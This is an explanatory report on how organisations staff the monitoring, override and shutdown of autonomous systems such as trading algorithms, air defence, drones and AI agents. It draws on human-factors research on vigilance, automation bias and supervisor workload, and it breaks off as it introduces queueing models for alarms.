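# The people who monitor, override and shut down autonomous decision systems

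## What supervising an autonomous system involves

An autonomous decision system is a deployed system that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Trading firms use such systems to buy and sell shares, armed forces use them to shoot down missiles, and businesses now give office and programming work to AI agents. All of these systems still need people to notice when they go wrong, correct them and, if necessary, turn them off. An organisation that runs such a system has to decide who those people are, what they must know and how many it needs.

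An order-placing algorithm is a simple example of an autonomous system. It reads an exchange's electronic order book, the running record of orders to buy and sell. If buy orders for a share pile up, the price will probably rise, so the algorithm buys quickly and sells after the rise. People write these algorithms, but as Min and Borch (2022) stress in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, the algorithms themselves decide to send an order, and the fastest react within millionths or even billionths of a second.

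In automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot air defence system detects and classifies an incoming object and fires at it unless a crew member intervenes (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017).

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that has access to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's email. A person gives it a goal, and the agent chooses the steps and carries them out. It can take a much wider range of actions than the systems in the other two cases. A trading algorithm can do little besides send and cancel orders, so its supervisor knows roughly what can go wrong, whereas an agent with a command line can fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

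Writers on the subject disagree about the word "autonomous". Firlej and Taeihagh report in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) that the literature tends to call simple mechanical responses "automatic" and complex rule-following "automated", and reserves "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn. By these definitions, most trading algorithms are only automated, because they follow instructions that people wrote. For a supervisor, though, whether a system learns matters less than whether it acts without a person's approval. The Pentagon's definition also leaves out learning. It counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator supervises it (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

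A machine can also act alone in one respect but not another. Firlej and Taeihagh cite precision-guided munitions, which steer themselves towards targets people chose, and a Samsung sentry gun, which finds targets with motion detectors but does not move or fire by itself.

### Monitoring, override and shutdown

Supervisors can watch a system, overrule it or stop it. The EU's AI Act lists these abilities separately in its article on human oversight. Under the July 2026 text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to monitor its operation and detect anomalies, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

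Monitoring changes nothing in the machine, only what people know about it. It still takes expertise, because a monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like at that moment. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, then, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The monitor can only judge at a higher level whether the decisions look acceptable. In a trading firm that means watching the number of orders, the size of the holdings and the running loss, since nobody can read the orders one by one. (People are also bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens.)

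An override cancels or replaces one decision while the system keeps running, as when a trader withdraws an order or a Patriot crew aborts a missile in flight. The supervisor needs information about the case that the system lacks or has misread, and must understand how the system makes decisions well enough to see why it went wrong. An override doesn't change the logic that produced the error, so a supervisor who has overridden the system five times in a minute is probably dealing with a fault and should consider stopping the system.

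A shutdown stops the system, or a defined part of it, from acting. The function that does this is called a kill switch. In EU trading law, it immediately cancels any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. The person using it can know little about the faulty decision, but needs to know what will happen next, especially whether the stopped system will be in a safe state, meaning one in which it does no further harm. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. An aircraft in flight cannot just stop, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

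Stopping an autonomous system does not always leave it in a safe state. A trading firm that cancels its open orders still owns what it has already bought, and the price can keep falling. Switching off an air defence battery prevents it from shooting down friendly aircraft, but also from intercepting enemy missiles. A stop can also protect the organisation that makes it while harming others. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US markets lost $1 trillion in value in under half an hour before they rebounded. Delayed data from the New York Stock Exchange had triggered checks in many firms' programs, which stopped trading as their designers intended. Min and Borch argue that these withdrawals reduced liquidity and drove prices down further. US regulators thought the pauses caused by delayed data were not a dominant factor, though later researchers have disputed that.

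### In the loop and on the loop

How much a supervisor can do depends on their role in each decision. Hawley defines in-the-loop control as people keeping selected key functions and making all or most of the decisions. Under on-the-loop control, also called supervisory control, the machine acts, and the person sets goals, watches and intervenes when needed. The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. Patriot, which has both modes, will not fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator halts it.

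The Pentagon sorts weapons in a similar way. Its "semi-autonomous" category roughly matches in-the-loop control and its "operator-supervised" category is closest to on-the-loop control, according to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The White House had by then ordered a review of the directive that contains these definitions. A weapon's category does not depend only on its hardware, because an organisation can choose to run a machine with less autonomy than it is capable of. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

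In-the-loop control is not always the stronger form. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's remark, made at international talks on autonomous weapons, that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends exercises little or no judgment. They distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which rests on the trust people can place in the system's performance after design work and testing. An organisation that cuts its live supervisors relies more on its designers and testers, whether or not it has hired more of them.

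Better machines have so far rarely eliminated the supervisor. Bainbridge observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves behind the tasks he or she "cannot think how to automate". These are often an arbitrary collection: checking that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, calling someone more experienced or taking over. Some tasks stay with people because automating them would cost more than it is worth, and others because the public will not accept a dangerous system with no person in it.

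Hawley, writing more than thirty years later, still found few systems without such residual functions. He places most current automation on a "dangerous middle ground". The software is brittle, meaning it copes poorly with unusual or ambiguous situations, and the people who must then step in have not been actively involved. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that the leftover work needs skilled people, because unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

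### Five roles and one malfunction

Several kinds of people share this work. Designers build, test and change the system; they include researchers, quantitative analysts and software engineers. Operators run it in live use. The operator is a trader in a trading firm and a crew member in an air defence unit. The Pentagon defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Support engineers keep the live system running and are the first to be called when it goes wrong. An independent monitor watches the system but does not report to the people who run it or profit from it.

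A senior person above them authorises deployment, deciding whether the system may go live, within what limits, and whether it may restart after a stop. Military policy also includes this role. The US Department of Defense requires people who authorise the use of autonomous weapons, direct their use or operate them to take appropriate care and comply with the law of war.

"Supervisor" means anyone among these people whose job includes watching the live system and intervening in it. In a small firm, one person may hold two of the posts, unless one of them is the independent monitor's, because an operator who also serves as the monitor is no longer independent.

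Suppose a trading firm runs an algorithm that trades one company's shares. A designer has changed the part that reads confirmations from the exchange, and the change passed its tests. The exchange then sends confirmations in a format the tests did not include, so the algorithm treats completed purchases as failed and sends each order again.

The operator is the first to notice that the firm holds twice as many shares as it should. She cancels the open order, which is an override, but the algorithm replaces it within a second. She calls the support engineer, who can see from the logs that the program is duplicating orders, but not why. Meanwhile the price is rising and the accidental holding shows a profit, so she is tempted to wait a few minutes for an explanation. The independent monitor is not tempted to wait. He sees that the firm's total exposure has passed its limit, and he doesn't need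 to understand confirmation formats to act on that, so he uses the kill switch.

The open orders are gone, but the firm still holds the shares, so it is not yet in a safe state. The operator sells the surplus by hand, slowly enough not to push the price down. The designer finds the error and tests a repair against the new format. The executive who authorised the algorithm then has to decide whether it may trade again, and should ask why the tests missed the case before she agrees. None of the five people could have handled the incident alone. For example, the monitor could stop the algorithm but needed the designer to repair it, and the designer was not watching it.

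In real incidents, the work is less neatly divided. Min and Borch spent time at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades futures in Chicago with machine-learning models. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables the firm relied on. Its trading system, in a data centre near Chicago, kept trading normally, but staff in London could no longer watch its orders at full speed. The head of trading led the response with the firm's infrastructure engineers, the network provider and the exchange. He tried a manual monitoring tool from the exchange, judged it too slow, and activated the kill switch.

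Tyler Capital stopped a working algorithm because nobody could supervise it properly, whereas most firms stop an algorithm because it is losing money. The firm still took almost 30 minutes to stop it, even though Min and Borch think it was probably more committed to reliability than most. They expect it would have responded faster to a critical failure.

### Why some systems leave so little time

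Half an hour is plenty of time in some industries and far too little in others, and two theories of accidents offer explanations for the difference. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He identified two properties of hazardous systems, complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, events combine in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, the output of one part feeds straight into the next with little slack, so people have little time or opportunity to intervene. Perrow held that in systems with both properties, serious accidents are "normal" in the sense that they will happen sooner or later however good the management is, and that extra safety devices may add to the complexity.

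Other researchers studied why accidents were so rare on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control. They used the term "high-reliability organisations" for those that run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute this record to five habits: staff look for small failures and report them, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to day-to-day operations, prepare to recover from the unexpected, and let the person with the relevant expertise lead in an emergency, whatever their rank.

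In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory for defining coupling imprecisely. Perrow put nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone technologies, yet none had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. They argue that air traffic control, a favourite example of the high reliability school, is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. This seems right, and it matters for staffing because slack is partly a design choice, and a supervisor's chance of catching an error depends on how much slack the designers left.

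High reliability also requires people to be there to act. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons quoted by Min and Borch, objects that people are present when a fully autonomous system is designed and launched but absent while it operates, when something goes wrong.

### Why trading is the usual comparison

Civilian evidence on these questions tends to come from financial trading. Computers have been replacing floor traders for decades, so firms have had time to learn how to staff live automation. The EU directive MiFID II, in effect since 2018, requires firms to fully test and properly monitor their trading systems. A more detailed regulation, RTS 6, sets organisational rules, including rules on staff.

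Failures in automated trading are also unusually well documented, because regulators investigate them and publish their findings. On 1 August 2012, dormant code at the US firm Knight Capital became active and sent millions of erroneous orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor soon bought it. Successful supervision is harder to study because trading firms are secretive, and Tyler Capital was a rare exception.

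Research on high reliability draws mostly on public institutions, which seldom face competitors or shareholders. Studying trading firms, which face both, also fills that gap. Perrow had noted that systems for detecting and answering missile attacks face an enemy with its own intentions, who is also watching and reacting. Min and Borch describe automated markets as a highly intensified version of the same situation, in which every firm's algorithms monitor and respond to everyone else's.

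## The tasks of a supervisor and the skills they demand

The invented trading firm needed five people to deal with one malfunction because intervening took several kinds of work. Somebody has to detect that the system is misbehaving, diagnose the cause, decide what to do, carry out the decision and restore service. People sometimes skip a step (the independent monitor stopped the algorithm before anyone knew what was wrong with it), but each step needs its own information and skill, and each can fail separately.

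### From detection to restored service

Supervisors detect faults by starting from a display or an alarm, which may show the number of orders, a running loss or a new track on a radar screen. They have to know what is normal for that hour and those conditions. The operator, who works with the system all day, usually knows this best. Supervisors miss faults when their attention lapses, but attentive people miss them too. *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) describes laboratory markets in which people traded alongside simple robots. A bug made the robots trade at prices far from equilibrium, and the experimenters discovered it only when they analysed the data afterwards. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control.

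To diagnose a fault, a supervisor uses logs, records of recent changes and the state of connected systems. The supervisor must also understand the machine well enough to tell which faults could cause the symptoms. A support engineer is best placed to diagnose familiar faults, and a designer to diagnose new ones. Misleading instruments can lead either to the wrong diagnosis. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically.

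Deciding whether to intervene takes less technical knowledge and more knowledge of consequences, such as how much another ten minutes of trading could cost and what a stop would leave exposed. An operator can decide on a single override, but the decision to shut down is safer with the independent monitor than with a trader who is tempted to wait, because the usual failure is delay.

To act, the supervisor needs a control that works, practice in using it and confirmation that the command has taken effect. The operator is normally closest to the control. Errors are often simple, like pressing the wrong button or sending a command over a dead connection, but two people can also work against each other. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, one pilot pushed his stick forward while another pulled back. Neither knew what the other was doing, because they couldn't feel each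 other's movements through the Airbus controls.

Restoring service starts with dealing with what the stopped system left behind, such as unwanted shares, half-finished tasks or undefended airspace. The operator, the designer and the person who authorised the system share this work, as they did in the trading firm. This step goes wrong when firms restart the system before finding the fault, or when nobody remembers how to do the work manually.

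### The time condition

An intervention succeeds only if the first four steps together take less time than the harm needs to become unacceptable. If T is that time, then:

detection time + diagnosis time + decision time + action time < T

The sum excludes restoring service because the system has stopped acting by then, although what it leaves behind can still cost money. When harm builds up at a steady rate, T is the largest tolerable loss divided by the loss per minute. When harm arrives all at once, as with a missile heading for a friendly aircraft, T is the time left before impact.

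Suppose a faulty system loses 2 units of money a minute and its owner can tolerate a loss of 10, so it must be stopped within 5 minutes. The operator takes 3 minutes to notice the fault, the support engineer takes 8 to diagnose it, a manager takes 4 to decide what to do, and the operator takes 1 more to stop the system. By then, 16 minutes have passed and the owner has lost 32 units. A preset loss limit of 10 units would stop the system after 5 minutes, even if nobody had diagnosed the fault.

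Better engineers would not rescue the human response. Even with instant diagnosis, the other steps take 8 minutes and cost 16 units. The owner gains more by letting the operator stop the system as soon as she sees a loss she cannot explain. That takes only 4 minutes and costs 8 units, slightly less than the automatic limit. But if the fault runs twice as fast, her advantage disappears:

| Response | Minutes to stop at 2 units a minute | Loss at 2 units a minute | Loss at 4 units a minute |
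|---|---|---|---|
| People carry out all four steps | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| People respond, with instant diagnosis | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Operator stops the system without asking | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Preset limit of 10 units | 5 | 10 | 10 |

People take roughly the same time to respond however quickly a fault loses money, so faster faults lead to larger losses. Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute in 2012, so even a 4-minute response would have cost it about $40 million. A preset limit caps the loss regardless of the fault's speed.

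Limits have their own weaknesses. A price can jump past the limit before the stop takes effect, and the limit is useless if the software miscounts the loss. A tight limit will also halt a healthy system on a bad day. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* gives a military example. Ships carry close-in guns, such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper, that fire automatically at incoming objects whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits that operators have set. The guns will destroy a friendly target that matches. In such a case, people made the decision when they set the limits, without knowing what would be in the air.

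### How long people can watch

Researchers have studied human weakness at detection since the Second World War. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed during the war that radar operators detected less as their watches wore on. Psychologists call this effect the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) write in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth then asked people to watch or listen for brief, occasional signals, and found a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

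In a later experiment, participants watched a clock-like dial for double steps of its pointer and also pressed buttons when lights flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly to the flashes as the session went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects.

Researchers still disagree about what declines as people keep watch. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting a signal. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by a signal and by background noise, divided by their standard deviation. A tired watcher may find the two harder to tell apart (lower d′), or may tell them apart as well as before but report only the clear cases (a stricter criterion). Early experiments by Broadbent and Gregory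 pointed to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment, in which participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows with one larger disk, which made up between 2% and 36% of the total. Sensitivity held steady over time and the criterion became slightly stricter, more so when targets were rare.

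Klein and Feltmate add that the watcher may simply have looked away or started daydreaming, which in the data can look like a mixture of the other two explanations. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that much of the decline in vigilance comes from response bias, driven by motivation and effort. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that commonly used tasks produce too few false alarms to measure sensitivity and criterion reliably. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause of the decline as a central problem.

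The dispute affects which remedies will help. If supervisors see the fault but hesitate to report it, the organisation can help by never punishing a false alarm. If they no longer see it, they need a break or an automatic alarm. It is also unclear how well the laboratory results apply to real jobs. Signals in some of the classic experiments came about 30 times an hour, whereas a good trading system might fail seriously once a year, which suggests that real supervisors do worse. But real supervisors usually have other work to keep them awake, and they know what is at stake.

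### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what people expect. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, yet designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Automation removes the easy parts of the operator's job, and the difficult parts become harder because the operator gets less practice. The operator also has to take over after something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

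Operators need time to resume control even when their skills are intact. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks that feel and must act on minimal information in an emergency. Bainbridge's observation comes from industrial practice rather than an experiment, so the half hour is not a measured recovery time.

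The Air France crash shows how little time a supervisor can have to act. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed to work, so control passed to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to push it down. After 1 minute and 17 seconds the plane was still above 30,000 feet, and recovery was theoretically easy. The angle of the wings then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, as if lowering the nose were a mistake. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people aboard died.

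Bainbridge argued that years of monitoring could make an experienced operator perform like an inexperienced one, because skills fade without use. She cited studies of process operators who had to move a plant to a new output level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly, while inexperienced operators sent it swinging around the target. Those studies compared different people, so they measure the benefit of skill, not how quickly it fades. Elish cites later research in which skills atrophied once automation took over, and notes that the two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses. Lost skill is a plausible part of the explanation for the crash, but one case is not enough to separate its effect from those of panic and confusing instruments.

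Bainbridge also worried that future monitors would lack experience of running a plant by hand. The monitors of her day often had that experience and relied on it.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may follow its wrong advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting good automated advice in favour of one's own judgment.

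*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, and some features were hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which the researchers had randomly made right or wrong, and the person could switch answers.

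People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Respondents who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. But switching is only a mistake if the advice is wrong, so these percentages measure willingness to follow advice, and a low rate could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness.

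A very reliable system makes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The paper also describes a fatal case of the opposite error, aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, according to the paper, rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system. If an organisation teaches its supervisors only to distrust the machine, they will therefore sometimes reject its output when it is right.

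### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing a system is effective at reducing risk if and only if they meet four conditions.

- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the system, the risk and the available interventions.
- *Causal power*: the person can change the outcome. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
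- *Self-control*: the person can choose a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a numbingly dull job can prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

These conditions fit the five steps quite well. Detection and diagnosis depend mainly on epistemic access, the decision on fitting intentions, and action on causal power, while self-control matters throughout. Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure weakens the conditions, and that an override available for only a split second may give no causal power at all. This is the time condition again, since a supervisor who needs 16 minutes has no real power over a harm that takes 5.

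Whether a supervisor has fitting intentions depends partly on how the job is designed. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct an AI system's unfairness. These duties conflict if fairness means inviting candidates who look weaker. A trader whose bonus depends on the algorithm faces a similar conflict. Accountability can also backfire, since a supervisor who has to file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand.

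The proposal is a conceptual analysis and, by design, does not specify how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" in a given setting. It works better as a checklist for a supervisor's post than as a measure of performance.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three items on the list are also what makes a person morally responsible. But people are sometimes blamed without meeting these conditions. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though here the blame protects the technology's reputation. After Three Mile Island, newspapers led with human error and put the control room's poor design near the end of the story.

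In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and its autonomous mode disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The local police chief nevertheless suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

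These operators did make mistakes. The driver was looking down, and Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover and that the plant operators made their accident worse. She objects that inquiries often look no further than the operators. But operators are not always blamed. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because months of investigation had already established the software error. Elish's argument is strongest where the employer made the task impossible. Appointing someone to watch a system that nobody could stop in time does not make it safer, and mostly determines in advance who will be blamed.

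*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants who had one.

### Whether training, breaks or better screens help

In the nearest thing to a recent test of training, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. Both groups did the aircraft task from the nine-country experiment. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong AI advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Yet the groups rejected correct advice almost equally often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

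Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training are likely reasons for the difference between the cadets and the public, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, knew more about AI, got more practice answers right (77% against 52%), and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, but cadets may also just take a military task more seriously. Sterz and colleagues report that exposing trainees to system errors can help them spot such errors later, but that the benefits of training are inconsistent across studies.

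Training is also limited because instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies, with regular simulator practice or a short spell of manual control in each shift. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although procedures and training would seldom work without it.

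The best support for rotation is indirect and comes from the vigilance experiments, in which short interruptions restored performance on laboratory tasks. This makes it sensible to take people off the screen at least every half hour. But each handover brings in someone who does not yet understand what the system is doing. Overlapping shifts would solve that problem but would require more staff.

Studies of interface design have had mixed results. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had to think about a case before making a final decision were less swayed by the system's answer, though they liked the system less. In other work, accuracy on certain tasks improved when a machine narrowed the options to a short list and a person chose from it. Bainbridge reported an older study in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking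 the computer added to their work. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that make people verify the output work best.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses co-design workshops and work design theory to develop advice for interface designers. It recommends, for example, that designers help supervisors master the system and see their contribution as meaningful. The advice is consistent with Sterz and colleagues' conditions, but a workshop cannot show that supervisors catch more errors when designers follow it.

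### Which steps to automate

Software should do the routine detection. People cannot keep watch for rare events, while a program can compare a loss with a limit thousands of times a second without tiring. People are still useful for noticing problems that nobody wrote an alarm for, provided they do enough real work with the system to know how it normally behaves. Somebody must also test the alarms, because a broken alarm is as silent as one on a system that is working properly.

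People can still handle diagnosis and restoration, helped by good logs, as long as the system is already stopped or restricted. The 8 minutes of diagnosis in the example are ruinous while losses mount but do little harm afterwards. This is a reason to stop the system first and diagnose the problem later, wherever stopping leads to a safe state. Stopping was unsafe at Three Mile Island, where the operators switched off an automatic response that should have been left running, so the rule has to specify the safe action in advance.

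How people and machines should divide deciding and acting depends on how soon harm would occur. If it would take a few seconds, both must be automatic, and people choose the limits beforehand. If it would take several minutes, Bainbridge thought a person could shut the process down by hand. For cases in between, she suggested that operators gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought, and that whatever they cannot complete in time be automated. In these cases, a supervisor can often act in time with standing permission to stop the system, but probably not if they must first telephone a manager.

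## How many supervisors are needed

Standing permission to stop a system is useless if nobody is on duty. An organisation has to decide how many supervisors it wants at work at any moment, and how many people it must employ to keep that number there day and night. The second question is mostly arithmetic, so it is easier to start with.

### Filling one post around the clock

A year has 8,760 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,700 of them, after holidays, sickness and training, so staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 / 1,700, or 5.15 people.

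This figure leaves out holidays, as a real roster shows. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants, the people who advise a driverless vehicle when it asks for help. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, gives its assistants 12-hour shifts and alternates weeks of four and three working days, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. That averages 42 hours a week, so four people exactly cover the 168 hours in a week, with nobody spare to cover holidays.

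Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, listed typical shifts of 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in its own letter to Markey. The hour of overlap lets the incoming assistant learn what is going on, but it turns a 24-hour day into 27 staffed hours and 5.15 people into 5.8. Breaks add more. May Mobility, a smaller company, gives its assistants ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. If somebody covered those breaks as well, the post would take about 6.5 people. (Even these breaks may come too late for someone watching a quiet screen, but the assistants have requests to answer.)

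Military drones need far more people. The US Air Force keeps a drone over an area continuously by rotating aircraft and crews. In the mid-2010s it aimed for about ten crews per patrol, each with a pilot and a sensor operator. That is nearly twice the calculated 5.15 crews, and briefings, extra training and a margin for busy periods probably explain much of the difference. Crews are also a small part of the total. By the Air Force's count in 2011, one continuous Predator patrol took 168 people, including maintenance staff and video analysts.

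A post needs fewer people if nobody has to sit at the screen. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, take turns on call and can do other work or sleep until an alarm reaches them. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends at least eight engineers for a team at one site, with two on call at a time, so that each serves one week in four. A team split between two sites should have at least six at each. Staffing two posts around the clock with someone awake at each desk would take more than ten people.

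Putting supervisors on call reduces the number needed but slows their response. Google typically allows an on-call engineer 5 minutes to respond for its most urgent services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. On-call duty would not suit a trading algorithm that can ruin its owner in 45 minutes, unless automatic limits contain the loss until the engineer can intervene.

### How many systems one person can handle

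Robotics researchers call the number of similar robots that one operator can handle "fan-out". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 paper on controlling robot swarms, attributes the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) defines neglect time as how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot once they turn to it. Then:

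fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot that can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 20 / 2 + 1 = 11, because the operator has time for ten others while it works alone. Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes would raise the fan-out to 21, and so would halving the interaction time to 1 minute, so a better screen can raise fan-out as much as a better robot can.

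One robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to the reciprocal of fan-out. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) calls this share robot attention demand. In the example it is 2 / 22, or 9%.

Measurements of fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle at once, vary a lot. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of only 2.30 for a search-and-rescue robot that could plan, which would have taken 43% of an operator's time, and 1.66 for one that could not, which would have taken 60%. Earlier work cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* found that one operator could command between eight and twelve robots at once. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood saw diminishing returns above about eight simulated robots in a search task, but suspected that the limit depended heavily on the task. The paper's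 own experiments included some tasks with no such limit.

The basic formula is optimistic because it works only if each robot needs help at the moment the operator becomes free. In practice two robots need help at once and one waits. A robot may also wait because the operator has not noticed its problem, or has lost track of what it was doing. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) therefore added waiting time to the denominator:

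fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 1 minute for its turn and 2 more while the operator works out what is going on, the fan-out falls from 11 to 5 (20 / 5 + 1). In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations of drone control, including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation.

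Waiting time also grows with the fleet. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a display for supervising drones, describes operators who switch between individual drones and the wider mission while piecing together information from separate camera feeds, data panels and maps. A larger fleet can increase their workload and reduce their awareness, so an organisation cannot use waiting times measured with three drones to plan for thirty.

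The US defence research agency DARPA set a much higher target in its OFFSET programme, which aimed to let a small infantry unit use up to 250 air and ground robots. By the basic formula, if one operator gave each robot 2 minutes, the robots would have to manage alone for 498 minutes, more than eight hours. With five operators controlling 50 robots each, the robots would still have to manage alone for 98 minutes. Operators cannot give that many robots individual attention, so they have to command groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, whereas one command to many robots spreads the interaction time across all of them. The operator then supervises only a handful of tactics, but a mistaken command reaches every robot in the group.

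### Alarms as a queue

Fan-out assumes that a supervisor attends to each system in turn. Many supervisors instead wait for alarms, which come irregularly, so a telephone exchange is a better model for their work. The Danish mathematician Agner Erlang worked out in the early twentieth century how many operators an exchange needed, and call centres still use his formula, Erlang C.

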